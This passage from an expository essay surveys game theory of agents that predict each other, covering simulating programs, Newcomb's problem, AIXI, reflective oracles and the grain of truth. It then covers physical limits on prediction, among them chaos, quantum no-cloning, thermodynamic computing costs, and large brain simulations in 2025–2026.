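2. If the prover cooperates, the simulator does too. It either cooperates outright or copies the prover.
3. So if it is provable that the simulator cooperates, the simulator cooperates, and this statement is itself provable from the two programs.
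4. By Löb's theorem, it is provable that the simulator cooperates.
5. The prover finds this proof and cooperates, and so the simulator cooperates as well.

Players can therefore reach the good outcome even when they use quite different methods, which the text-comparing program cannot do. But if an opponent is something like a large neural network, proofs about it may be very hard to find, whereas anyone who has the network can run it.

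### Three or more programs

The same method fails with a third player if each program simulates both of the others. With ε at 0.05, each program starts 1.9 simulations on average, and each of these starts 1.9 more, so the average number grows without limit. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that the chance of ever halting is at most ε/(1 − ε), or about 5%.

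A program could simulate just one opponent, chosen at random. This is enough in some games, including a three-player prisoner's dilemma, where anyone who sees a defection can punish everybody by defecting. It isn't enough when the punishment must target a particular player. If A simulates B and sees B defect, B may be the culprit, or may only be punishing C for a defection in a simulation nested inside A's.

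Cooper and her co-authors instead have each program set the depth of its simulations at the start. All the programs read the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1, and each counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the list begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.02 and ε is 0.05, the depth is three. The program then runs every player's program, including its own, on shortened versions of the list. Removing the first number gives a depth of two, removing the first two gives one, and removing the first three gives zero. A program at depth zero moves immediately. The depth always shrinks, so the simulations end. The program can treat their results as the history of a repeated game, check who defected first, and respond.

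The number of simulations multiplies at each level. If the programs reran a simulation each time they needed its result, their average running time would be infinite for small ε, even though they always halt. But most of the simulations are duplicates, so a program that stores its results finishes in a reasonable time on average.

Cooper and colleagues prove that simulating programs with a shared list of random numbers can achieve nearly everything in Tennenholtz's theorem. These programs can reach any possible set of average payoffs that gives every player more than their minimax payoff, including sets that require coordinated random choices.

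This is no longer true if each program has its own private random numbers. In one example, three pirates have stolen 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, they get 10 each. A pirate who defects while the others cooperate gets 14, and the others get nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. If two pirates do, the lawyer enforces an equal split that leaves everybody with 9. If only one does, the lawyer can't stop a defector.

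Suppose the first pirate's program defects three-quarters of the time, based on a random number that stays the same in all the simulations any one pirate runs. Each of the other two has a three-quarters chance of seeing any defection. Their random numbers are independent, so both see it and hire a lawyer only nine times in sixteen. The first pirate gets 10.75 gold pieces on average, more than the 10 from cooperating. If the others punish by defecting instead, the average is about 10.66. Cooper and colleagues extend the argument to every program that learns about its opponents only by running them, except programs that can punish others by refusing to halt. Without shared random numbers, none of these programs can keep all three pirates cooperating.

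Better simulation still helps in some games. Suppose an investor can keep $3 or send it to a trustee, where it doubles to $6. The trustee either keeps everything or returns $4. The investor's program could simulate the trustee's program once and send the money if the simulated trustee returns the $4. But a trustee that randomly keeps everything a quarter of the time would then earn $2.25 on average, compared with $2 if it always returned the $4. If the investor's program runs two independent simulations and sends the money only when both return the $4, that trustee's average falls to about $1.69. Nobody has worked out exactly which outcomes simulating programs can achieve without shared random numbers.

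### When out-computing the predictor backfires

Each player in the program games gains from being able to predict the other, but that ability can hurt an agent in Newcomb's problem, named after the physicist William Newcomb. The agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a clear box that contains $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. One-boxers point out that people who take only the closed box end up rich. Two-boxers reply that the money is already in the box or not, and that taking both adds $1,000 either way.

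In the usual story the predictor is far more powerful than the agent. The philosopher Gary Drescher described a version, now called "agent simulates predictor", in which the agent has more computing power. Before choosing, it runs the predictor's whole calculation and finds out what the closed box contains:

| Prediction the agent finds | Takes the closed box | Takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
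| Both boxes | $0 | $1,000 |

An agent that treats the prediction as settled will take both boxes in either row. The predictor can easily work this out without following the agent's long calculation, because both results lead to the same choice. So it leaves the closed box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. A weaker agent that couldn't run the predictor, and trusted it to be right, would take only the closed box and get $1,000,000. For the powerful agent, "both boxes" is the only prediction that comes true, and so the only fixed point.

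The forum post *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* compares two formal versions in which the agent and the predictor both search for proofs. One of them uses Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and searches without limit. The other uses the stronger axioms of set theory but can only find proofs up to a certain length. Set theory can prove that everything provable in Peano arithmetic is true.

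If the agent has the unlimited search and the predictor has the stronger axioms, the agent does badly. It can check every step of the predictor's calculation, but it can't prove from its own axioms that the predictor's conclusions are reliable. So it treats the prediction as a plain fact, takes both boxes, and finds the closed one empty. If the predictor has the unlimited search and the agent has the stronger axioms, the agent does well. It can't repeat the predictor's search, but it can prove that it will take one box exactly when the predictor finds a proof that it will. It can therefore prove that taking one box pays $1,000,000, so it takes one box.

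This comparison suggests that computing power isn't harmful in itself. The agent needs to recognise that the prediction depends on what it does, and in these models stronger axioms let it recognise this, while a longer search doesn't. A commenter on the post thought the losing agent might be right to take both boxes, since it has no proof that the predictor's axioms are consistent, but still found it worrying that the agent proves that taking one box would pay $0. As with the five-and-ten agent, that statement is true only because the agent never takes just one box.

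Another answer is for the agent to choose before it knows too much. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski proposes that an agent should use its beliefs from an early stage of its thinking to choose a policy, meaning a rule for what to do after any later discovery. At that stage it hasn't calculated the prediction, so it can still believe that the prediction will match its policy. It adopts the policy of taking one box, follows it whatever it later finds out, and gets the $1,000,000. But the agent has to choose after it has formed sensible beliefs about everything else and before it has worked out the prediction, and the proposal doesn't specify when that is. Demski calls the method "just a dirty trick" that provides no insight.

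An agent that met many such predictors could also learn from experience that the closed box is full when it takes only that box. This wouldn't help an agent that faces the choice only once, and it wouldn't persuade a committed two-boxer, who accepts that predictors reward one-boxing but denies that this is a reason to do it.

### Why AIXI can't believe in another AIXI

Most agents can't read each other's programs, so they have to learn about each other by watching. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, is a useful test case because it considers every environment a computer could run, meaning every program that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. AIXI gives an environment whose shortest program is n bits long a starting weight proportional to 2^−n, so an environment with a program ten bits shorter gets 1,024 times the weight. It then updates the weights by Bayes' rule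 as observations come in, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward.

AIXI isn't computable, because finding the exact weights means knowing what every program will output, including programs that run forever without producing anything. So an environment that contains another AIXI isn't on AIXI's list and has a weight of zero. Bayes' rule updates weights by multiplying them, so no amount of evidence can raise a weight of zero.

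If two AIXIs play against each other, each therefore treats it as impossible that the other is an AIXI. They might still predict each other fairly well if some ordinary program behaves much like an AIXI. But the theorem guaranteeing that AIXI's forecasts become accurate doesn't apply, because it requires the true environment to be one that AIXI considers possible.

A smaller list doesn't solve the problem. Suppose we allow only environments that need at most a million steps per move. A computer can then run the agent, but the agent has to run all these environments and plan ahead in them, which takes far more than a million steps. So an opponent of the same kind again falls outside its list.

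### Players who can't learn to predict each other

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied this requirement in 1993 for games that repeat forever. Each player starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, updates them by Bayes' rule, and always chooses the best strategy given those beliefs. A player's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give a positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if every player's beliefs contain a grain of truth, the players' forecasts eventually become accurate and their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

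A small grain is enough because a player's initial doubt can worsen her forecasts by only a limited amount. Suppose she gives the truth a probability of one in a thousand. She then gives any sequence of events at least a thousandth of its true probability. Over an endless game, her forecasts can do worse than perfect ones by at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10, bits of surprise in total, so she can't keep making large errors forever.

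It is hard to find beliefs that contain a grain of truth for everybody at once. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails. Ruth wins the round if the coins match, and Sam wins if they differ. Suppose Ruth's beliefs allow her to learn any definite rule that Sam might follow, and Sam's beliefs allow the same for Ruth's rules. If both played by such rules, they would eventually predict each other's coins and both win nearly every round. But only one player can win a round, so at least one must be following a rule that the other's beliefs leave out. John Nachbar proved in 1997 that this conflict arises in many repeated games. When players' beliefs cover a rich range of strategies in an even-handed way, the best replies to those beliefs tend to fall outside that range.

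Ruth and Sam could avoid this by tossing their coins. But Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that rational players may have no reason to toss them. They changed each payoff in a game like matching pennies by a small random amount, which the player's opponent doesn't know. A rational Ruth will toss her coin only if her forecast of Sam makes heads and tails exactly equally good for her. With random payoffs this almost never happens, so she nearly always chooses one side for certain. Sam may put her chance of playing heads near 50% when it is 0% or 100%. If he learns to predict her better, he will change his own play to take advantage, Ruth will see the change and respond, and his forecast will be wrong again. Foster and Young proved that in such games perfectly rational players can't learn to predict each other, even approximately, whatever learning method they use.

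This result is stronger than the contrarian lamp example because both players are only trying to win, not to be unpredictable. It doesn't conflict with Foster and Vohra's method, which guarantees only calibration.

### Oracles that are allowed to toss a coin

Programs that simulate each other never halt, and a method that always predicted their exact output could be turned against itself. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano avoid both problems in *Reflective Oracles* (2015) by having agents ask about probabilities. An oracle, in computer science, is an imaginary device that answers questions for a program in a single step. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than p?", where M may itself consult the same oracle. It has to follow two rules:

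- If the probability that M outputs 1 is greater than p, the oracle answers yes.
- If the probability that M outputs 0 is greater than 1 − p, the oracle answers no.

If neither condition holds, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds. For a program that always halts with 0 or 1, this happens only when the probability of a 1 is exactly p.

Suppose M asks the oracle whether M itself outputs 1 with a probability above one-half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The oracle can't always give the same answer. If it always answered yes, M would always output 0, and the rules would require a no. Always answering no fails too, because M would then always output 1. If the oracle instead answers yes with probability a, M outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. The rules allow a random answer only if this probability is exactly one-half, so a must also be one-half. With a threshold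 of 30%, the oracle would have to answer yes 70% of the time.

The derivation for the contrarian lamp also ended with a prediction of one-half, which the screen couldn't show. The oracle can handle M because it only has to be right about the probabilities of M's outputs, and nobody can use it to find out what M will output this time. Fallenstein and her co-authors prove that some oracle satisfies the rules for all programs at once, however the programs refer to each other.

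Two copiers that ask a reflective oracle about each other, instead of simulating each other, will both halt. But some reflective oracles make both cooperate and others make both defect, so the result depends on which oracle they have.

### A solution to the grain of truth problem

In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein replaced AIXI's list of environments with all those that a computer can run with the help of a reflective oracle. The new list includes every ordinary computable environment and, unlike AIXI's, environments that contain agents that use the same list.

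It does so because an agent can make its best choice by consulting the oracle. Suppose action a has an expected value of 0.7 and action b has 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent can describe a program that outputs 1 with a probability of one-half plus half the difference, which is 0.6 here, and ask the oracle whether this probability is above one-half. If it is, a is better. If the two actions are equally good, the probability is exactly one-half and the oracle may answer at random, but then either choice is fine. So the best policy for an agent with this list needs only a computer and the oracle, and the agent is simple enough to be part of its own hypotheses. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), concludes that such an agent has a grain of truth even among other agents of equal power.

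In matching pennies, Ruth and Sam can both be agents of this kind. If each comes to expect the other to play heads half the time, heads and tails are equally good choices, and the oracle's random answers can make each play heads half the time. Both forecasts are then correct, and neither player can exploit the other. Nachbar's conflict doesn't arise, because the strategies are no longer definite rules. Foster and Young's theorem probably doesn't apply, because it assumes payoffs drawn from a continuous range. Most numbers in such a range have no finite description, so strategies that depend on them needn't appear on a list of programs.

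An agent whose beliefs contain a grain of truth can still act badly in an unfamiliar environment, because it may stop exploring too soon and never find out what it has missed. Leike and colleagues address this with Thompson sampling. The agent picks one hypothesis at random, according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. They prove that agents that do this eventually play approximate Nash equilibria in any computable environment with several agents, even if they don't know the environment at the start.

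All the agents have to share one oracle. Many oracles satisfy the rules, and agents with different ones could each have beliefs that are consistent on their own but incompatible with the others'. So the shared oracle helps coordinate the agents, as the shared list of random numbers does for simulating programs.

No computer can act exactly as a reflective oracle, but a computer can approach one. Leike and his co-authors prove that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means that an algorithm can make a series of guesses that converge on the oracle's answers. The halting problem is limit-computable too. An algorithm can guess that a program never halts, run the program, and change the guess if it stops. The guess will eventually be right, but while it is still "never", the algorithm can't tell whether it will have to change. An agent with a deadline can therefore use its latest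 guess about another agent, but it has no general way to know how good that guess is.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, develop the solution for games where players move in turn and may not know the rules. They construct a class of strategies that contains the best replies to beliefs about the class itself, and show that for unknown games it also contains the Thompson sampling versions of these replies. They also use the method to construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy.

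Another framework, published in November 2025, starts from self-prediction. Standard theories, including AIXI, treat an agent's actions as free choices made from outside the world. In this framework, an agent treats itself as part of the universe it is uncertain about, and predicts its own actions along with its observations. It can then learn that other agents run similar programs and make similar choices to its own. In a prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy, the agent's expectation that it will cooperate is evidence that the copy will too, and each can end up with $3 instead of the $1 that ordinary reasoning would give them. A two-boxer would object to this as well, because the copy's move doesn't depend on what the agent does now.

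## Measurement, memory and energy limits on simulating physical systems

Simulating a physical system takes measurement, memory and energy, even when the system doesn't react to predictions. Two agents that model each other are hard to predict because each one's behaviour depends on what the other concludes. A steel ball rolling across a table has no such dependence, and physicists have known its laws of motion for centuries, but a predictor still has to measure the ball's position and velocity, store the results, and use energy to compute what happens next.

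### How far ahead a measurement reaches

Every measurement has some error. Often this hardly matters, because a small error at the start is still small much later. A system is chaotic if small errors grow exponentially. Mathematicians call the rate of growth the Lyapunov exponent, written L here. If the initial error is δ₀, the error after time t is about

δ(t) = δ₀ e^(Lt).

Suppose the forecaster can tolerate an error of up to a. Setting δ(t) equal to a and taking logarithms gives the prediction horizon, the time at which the forecast stops being good enough:

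t = (1/L) ln(a/δ₀).

If a system has an L of 1 per day and a forecaster can tolerate an error of a kilometre, instruments accurate to a metre give an a/δ₀ of 1,000 and a horizon of about 6.9 days. Instruments accurate to a millimetre add only another 6.9 days. In general, measuring 1,000 times more precisely adds about 6.9/L to the horizon, however precise the instruments already were.

The formula is an approximation that holds only while the errors are small, and L is an average, since errors grow faster in some states than in others. Even so, a faster computer doesn't extend this horizon. Calculating more precisely is easy, because ten extra bits per number make the stored value about a thousand times finer. But if the instruments can't supply those bits, the computer has to guess them, and its precise calculation then describes a slightly different system.

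### Twelve bounces in a pinball machine

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) used chaos theory to respond to Laplace's idea of an intellect that could predict everything. They considered an intelligence that had as much computing power and memory as it wanted but had to obey the laws of physics. They concluded that it could reliably predict chaotic systems for only a short time, though it might still predict their long-run statistics.

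Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, considers a ball bouncing without friction among three fixed round disks. Each disk has a radius of 2 cm, and they stand in a triangle with gaps of 5 cm between them. Suppose two balls approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart.

1. They hit the disk at slightly different points. The surface at those points faces directions that differ by an angle of at least d divided by the radius.
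2. Bouncing doubles this angle, so the balls leave on paths that spread apart.
3. The next disk is at least 5 cm away. By the time the balls reach it, they are at least 2 × 5/2 = 5 times as far apart as before.

Twelve bounces multiply the error by at least 5^12, or about 244 million. An initial error the size of an atom, 10^−10 metres, grows to at least 2.4 cm, so one ball could hit the middle of a disk that the other misses. If we count time in bounces, L is at least ln 5, or about 1.6, so measuring a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by at most about four bounces.

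If a pinball weighs 80 grams and moves at a metre a second, Heisenberg's uncertainty principle allows the error in its position at the next disk to be as small as about 10^−17 metres. That error would take up to 22 bounces to reach 2 cm. Heninger argues that the limit in principle is 12 bounces, because fixing the ball's position more finely than an atom would make its velocity uncertain. This is too strict for something as heavy as a pinball. The limit of 12 has more to do with the atomic roughness of the disks and the vibration of their atoms. Still, making the error ten million times smaller gains only ten bounces, and quantum mechanics prevents the predictor from going much further.

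Heninger also inferred a limit on how well anyone can play pinball. A commenter on the forum copy of *You can’t predict a game of pinball* objected that this doesn't follow from the unpredictability of an idealised table with no player. Heninger's own description of expert play supports the objection. Professionals catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at ramps where its path is easy to predict, so they rarely need to foresee a long series of bounces. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* likewise accepts that chaos limits prediction but denies that this would stop a superintelligence from outsmarting people.

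### Chaos in brains

Whether chaos makes people unpredictable is harder to establish. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews experiments on nervous systems of different sizes and finds both chaotic and regular behaviour at nearly every scale.

One of the clearest experiments on chaos in the nervous system used flashing lights. Below nine flashes a second, the retina of a salamander or a person responds to every flash in the same way. Above nine, the responses alternate between two forms. Above 12, the pattern repeats only every four flashes, and above 15 it becomes chaotic. This series of doublings is a well-known route into chaos. In rabbits, activity in the part of the brain that handles smell is normally chaotic, but when the rabbit recognises a smell, it settles into a regular rhythm specific to that smell.

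Some experiments also measured how fast errors grow. In a group of connected neurons from guinea pigs, the uncertainty doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds. In recordings of human brains during epileptic seizures, it doubled every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. Ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand, so measuring a thousand times more precisely would extend predictions by at most a tenth of a second for the guinea pig neurons and by three to five seconds for the seizures.

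Researchers disagree about whether the normal activity of a whole human brain is chaotic. Some scalp electrode recordings look chaotic, but certain kinds of noise would look much the same. Researchers also don't know whether the brain amplifies disturbances all the way from single atoms to behaviour. A digital computer doesn't, because its designers made each bit stay at 0 or 1 despite the jostling of atoms. If some intermediate level of the brain similarly averages out the jostling, a predictor could ignore everything below that level. Heninger and Johnson think it likely that chaos makes some important aspects of behaviour inherently unpredictable, but they present this as a judgement on an unsolved question.

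AI Impacts concludes that nobody could completely predict a human brain. That is probably right if it means predicting when every neuron fires. But a forecast based on a person's habits doesn't depend on modeling their neurons, so it can still be accurate when errors about the neurons grow very large.

### Quantum states that nobody can copy

A predictor can usually learn a classical system's state more accurately by measuring it more carefully, but quantum mechanics limits this. A qubit, the quantum version of a bit, has two basic states, written |0⟩ and |1⟩, but it can also be in a combination of them called a superposition. Measuring the qubit gives only 0 or 1 and generally destroys the superposition, so the predictor can't read the state directly. It also can't make many copies of the qubit and measure those, because no machine can copy an unknown quantum state.

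The proof of this no-cloning theorem is short.

1. Suppose a machine copies both basic states correctly. It turns |0⟩ into |00⟩, meaning two qubits that are both in state 0, and it turns |1⟩ into |11⟩.
2. Quantum mechanics is linear, which means that whatever a process does to two states, it does to each part of their superposition.
3. So if the machine receives an equal superposition of |0⟩ and |1⟩, it produces an equal superposition of |00⟩ and |11⟩.
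4. Two separate copies of the original would instead be an equal superposition of |00⟩, |01⟩, |10⟩ and |11⟩.
5. These are different states. In the first, measurements of the two qubits always agree, while in the second they agree only half the time. So the machine has failed to copy the superposition.

A machine can copy a qubit imperfectly, or transfer its exact state to another qubit, but the transfer destroys the original state. The no-cloning theorem doesn't rule out copying ordinary information, such as a DNA sequence or a diagram of which neurons connect to which.

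The computer scientist Scott Aaronson applied the theorem to people in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). He asked whether a machine could scan a person without killing them and then predict their choices, or at least give accurate probabilities for them. Ordinary quantum randomness wouldn't prevent this, because physicists can give exact probabilities for the decay of a radioactive atom. Aaronson was interested in cases where the predictor has no good basis even for a probability. He speculated that some quantum states left over from the early universe might be unpredictable in this way, and that chaos in the brain might amplify them until they affect a choice. A scanner couldn't read or copy those states exactly, so it would miss something the choice depended on.

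Aaronson treated this as a possibility that experiments could refute, since accurate forecasts from the scanner would show that it was wrong. The idea also requires the brain to depend on fine quantum detail, and AI Impacts found no evidence that it does. European robins probably sense the earth's magnetic field through the quantum states of pairs of electrons, but nobody has found a comparable process in the human brain. If neurons work like noisy classical parts, the no-cloning theorem would not prevent the scanner from working.

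### Private random bits

A target can also make itself unpredictable on purpose, with far less effort. Suppose that each night, after the predictor has made its forecast, a guard tosses three coins to choose which of eight doors to watch. Even a predictor that knows everything about the guard's character and methods can do no better than give each door a probability of one in eight. Its chance of naming the right door on ten nights in a row is about one in a billion.

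This protection depends on how the guard gets the random bits. If they come from a computer program that stretches a short secret number into a long random-looking sequence, a predictor that learns the number can predict every door. If the guard tossed the coins last week and wrote down the results, the predictor can find the list. Even an ordinary coin toss is a mechanical process that somebody might measure well enough to predict. But if the guard measures a qubit in an equal superposition, then according to standard quantum mechanics, no earlier record of the result exists.

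Unlike with the contrarian lamp, a forecast of one in eight for each door stays correct even if the guard hears it, so the predictor can be honest and reliable without knowing what the guard will do. A faithful simulation wouldn't improve the forecast, because it would only sample the guard's behaviour, as Oesterheld's program does when its opponent randomises.

AI Impacts suggests that chaos could give animals a similar source of randomness by amplifying tiny disturbances in the brain, which would help an animal that needs to avoid being predicted. This is speculative, but even if it is wrong, a person can still randomize a choice by flipping a coin.

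### The memory needed for fifty qubits

Even a predictor with all the measurements it needs must store and process them, which takes unusually large amounts of memory and computation for quantum systems. Three classical bits are always in one of eight states, so three bits of memory can record them. Three qubits can be in a superposition of all eight states, and a full description needs a number, called an amplitude, for each. In general, n qubits need 2^n amplitudes.

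An amplitude is a complex number, which usually takes 16 bytes to store. Storing the 2^50 amplitudes for 50 qubits therefore takes about 18 petabytes (18 million gigabytes), and each further qubit doubles the total. The Chinese supercomputer LineShine has about 13 petabytes of memory, based on figures in *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which is enough for 49 qubits but not 50.

These requirements apply to a simulation that keeps the complete state of any possible system of n qubits. Some systems require much less, such as those whose qubits are only weakly linked. A computer can also calculate one amplitude at a time by adding up the contributions of all the ways the system could have reached that result. This needs little memory but in general takes exponentially long, as do methods that save memory by recalculating results.

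A quantum computer avoids the memory problem, because it can represent the target's n qubits with about n qubits of its own. If each part of the target interacts with only a few others, it can also simulate how the target changes in a reasonable time. But its output is a quantum state, and measuring that state gives one random result out of many, so the predictor has to repeat the simulation to estimate the probabilities. The quantum computer also doesn't help the predictor find out the target's starting state, and the no-cloning theorem still applies.

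### The energy cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that any computer that erases a bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat. Before the erasure the bit may be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is always 0, so the memory has half as many possible states. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy, which measures how many microscopic states are possible, can't decrease. The surroundings therefore have to make up the difference. The minimum heat is

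kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At about room temperature this is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules, so a computer at the limit could erase about 3.5 × 10^20 bits a second with one watt.

The bound applies only to erasing information. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can avoid almost all erasure by keeping its intermediate results, copying out the answer, and then running backwards to restore its memory. This takes more time and memory, but in principle the computer can do any number of steps while producing very little heat.

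The same reasoning shows that the second law of thermodynamics doesn't rule out measuring the motion of individual atoms. AI Impacts argues that even a superintelligence couldn't make such measurements, because a being that could track every molecule of a gas could open and close a small gate to let fast molecules through one way and slow ones the other. One side would become hot and the other cold without any work, which the second law forbids. In Bennett's answer to this puzzle, known as Maxwell's demon, the being can make its measurements but must eventually erase its records, which takes at least as much work as the sorting made available.

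Measuring molecules therefore takes energy under the second law, but a single snapshot doesn't take very much. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10^22 molecules. If the predictor records 100 bits about each, erasing the records takes at least 7,000 joules, enough to warm a litre of water by less than two degrees. Storing the records is much harder, because they would fill the memory of more than 20 million LineShine computers.

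### Limits for a kilogram and for the universe

Physics also limits how fast a computer can run. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Lloyd calculated this limit for a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. He used the Margolus–Levitin theorem, under which a system with energy E can pass through at most 2E/(πħ) distinguishable states a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. A kilogram contains about 9 × 10^16 joules by E = mc², so the limit is about 5 × 10^50 operations a second.

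To reach Lloyd's limit, the computer would have to use all its mass as energy for computing, which would make it a ball of radiation at hundreds of millions of degrees. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* puts the limit for a computer that stores its qubits in atomic nuclei at about 10^40 operations a second. It also argues that gravity's effect on clocks lowers Lloyd's limit by a factor of a thousand if the computer works on many operations in parallel, and by a factor of a billion if it does them one after another. These figures are upper limits that follow from general laws, and nobody knows how to build a machine that comes close to them.

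In *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002), Lloyd did the same calculation for the part of the universe whose light has had time to reach us since the Big Bang. He found that this region can have performed at most about 10^120 operations on 10^90 bits, as *Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation* reports. The bit count excludes any information stored in gravity, and the operation count assumes that all the region's energy goes into computing.

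Lloyd also interpreted these figures as the minimum a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe accurately. A computer inside the universe can't meet that requirement, because it can use only part of the universe's matter and energy. An ordinary computer would need far more memory, since a complete description of just 300 qubits has about 2 × 10^90 amplitudes. Storing even one bit for each amplitude would take more bits than the universe has.

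### How much computing a brain needs

A brain lies well within these limits, at least on paper. How much computing it needs depends on which details affect its behaviour. In their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated what a computer would need to simulate a human brain in real time:

| Smallest thing in the model | Operations a second |
|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 |
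| Single neurons that send spikes | 10^18 |
| Electrical activity inside each neuron | 10^22 |
| Amounts of each protein | 10^26 |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 |

These estimates are rough, but their range is so wide that the choice of level matters far more than any arithmetic error. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) say it is unresolved which biological details a faithful model needs.

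Modellers would like to replace each neuron with a few simple equations. Heninger and Johnson argue that if a neuron behaves chaotically, any such equations may be too inaccurate, and modellers would have to describe its proteins instead. If a protein amplifies even smaller disturbances, they might need quantum mechanics. But a more detailed model helps predict a particular brain only if someone can measure that brain in the same detail.

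### The largest simulations of 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 a team from Japan and the Allen Institute in Seattle presented a simulation of a whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. According to GeekWire (2025), it has nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, the connections between neurons. The model divides each neuron into a branching tree of hundreds of compartments to track electrical activity inside the cell. Fugaku needed up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute said that models this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time.

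The model's connections don't change with experience, as an animal's do when it learns. It has no detailed input from the senses and leaves out neuromodulators, chemicals that alter how whole groups of neurons behave. It also covers only the cortex, which has about 10 million of the mouse brain's 70 million neurons.

We can use this run to check the 2008 estimates. Feng and colleagues give its speed as about 7.3 × 10^15 operations a second. Each simulated second took 32 seconds to run, so it required about 2.3 × 10^17 operations, or about 26 billion per neuron. Simulating the 86 billion neurons of a human brain in real time at the same level of detail would take about 2 × 10^21 operations a second. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for this level was 10^22, only about five times as high.

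Other teams have used much simpler neurons. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) treated each neuron as a single point that sends spikes. They simulated 32 areas of a macaque's visual cortex, each represented by one square millimetre of tissue. The model had 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses, and 32 graphics processors took about 15 seconds to simulate each second of activity.

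Golosio and colleagues also estimated that their method could simulate 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany. The largest network they report running had about 230 million neurons and used 1,024 processors. Tangermann, in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, says the team had already run the larger simulation on JUPITER, but in the paper it is a projection.

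In September 2026 Feng and colleagues reported a simulation with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain, and 100 trillion synapses. It ran on 18,432 of LineShine's nodes. The main part of the calculation took about 2,900 seconds, but they don't report how much brain activity this covered, so the slowdown factor is unknown.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Type of neuron | Seconds of computing per simulated second |
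|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku | about 9 million | 26 billion | hundreds of compartments | up to 32 |
| Macaque visual areas | 4.1 million | 24 billion | single point | about 15 |
| Human-sized network on LineShine | 86 billion | 100 trillion | single point | not reported |

### A brain-sized model is not a particular brain

For the network on LineShine, Feng and colleagues used brain scans to estimate how many neurons each small region should have and how strongly the regions connect. They then drew the individual connections at random, so the network isn't a copy of anybody's brain. The synapses never change, because the team judged that too little is known about how synapses change across the brain. The team acknowledges an apparent mismatch between the output of such simulations and brain scans of real activity.

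The random connections also save a lot of memory, because the computer can regenerate the same synapses from a short starting number whenever a neuron fires instead of storing them. In a test on a small part of the brain, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 21.8% of the original. A real person's connections probably can't be generated from such a short description, so the computer would have to store them. At ten bytes per synapse, that would take a petabyte, which LineShine has room for.

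Getting those data is much harder than storing them. To map every synapse, researchers have to preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. They can do this only after death, so the map comes too late to predict what the person will do. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost at roughly $100 per neuron in recent projects on young zebrafish. At that price, mapping a human brain would cost about $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace.

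The map would also leave out much of what a simulation needs. Most such maps contain little information about the molecules that determine how strong a synapse is, and they don't show what the neurons are doing at a given moment, which is the simulation's starting state. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no method has yet recorded every spike from at least 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once.

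### Which limits better hardware would remove

Some of these are ordinary engineering problems. LineShine's nodes could in theory do about 2.2 × 10^18 operations a second, but the brain simulation achieved only about 1% of that because the processors spend most of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise name memory and the links between processors as the main hardware obstacles to simulating mammal-sized brains. Better machines can reduce both obstacles. In *Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations*, Igarashi expects a cell-level simulation of a whole mouse brain around 2034 and of a human brain some time after 2044. These dates depend on progress in mapping and recording brains as well as on faster computers.

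Physical limits allow much more computation. At 10^22 operations a second, a computer that erased 100 bits per operation at Landauer's limit would need about 3 kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric kettle. Simulating single molecules would take 10^43 operations a second. Even if each operation erased only one bit, the computer would release over 100,000 times as much power as the earth receives from the sun. It would therefore have to avoid almost all erasure, which Bennett's method allows in principle. Lloyd's limit would permit 10^43 operations a second in one kilogram of matter, but a computer made of atomic nuclei would need about a tonne.

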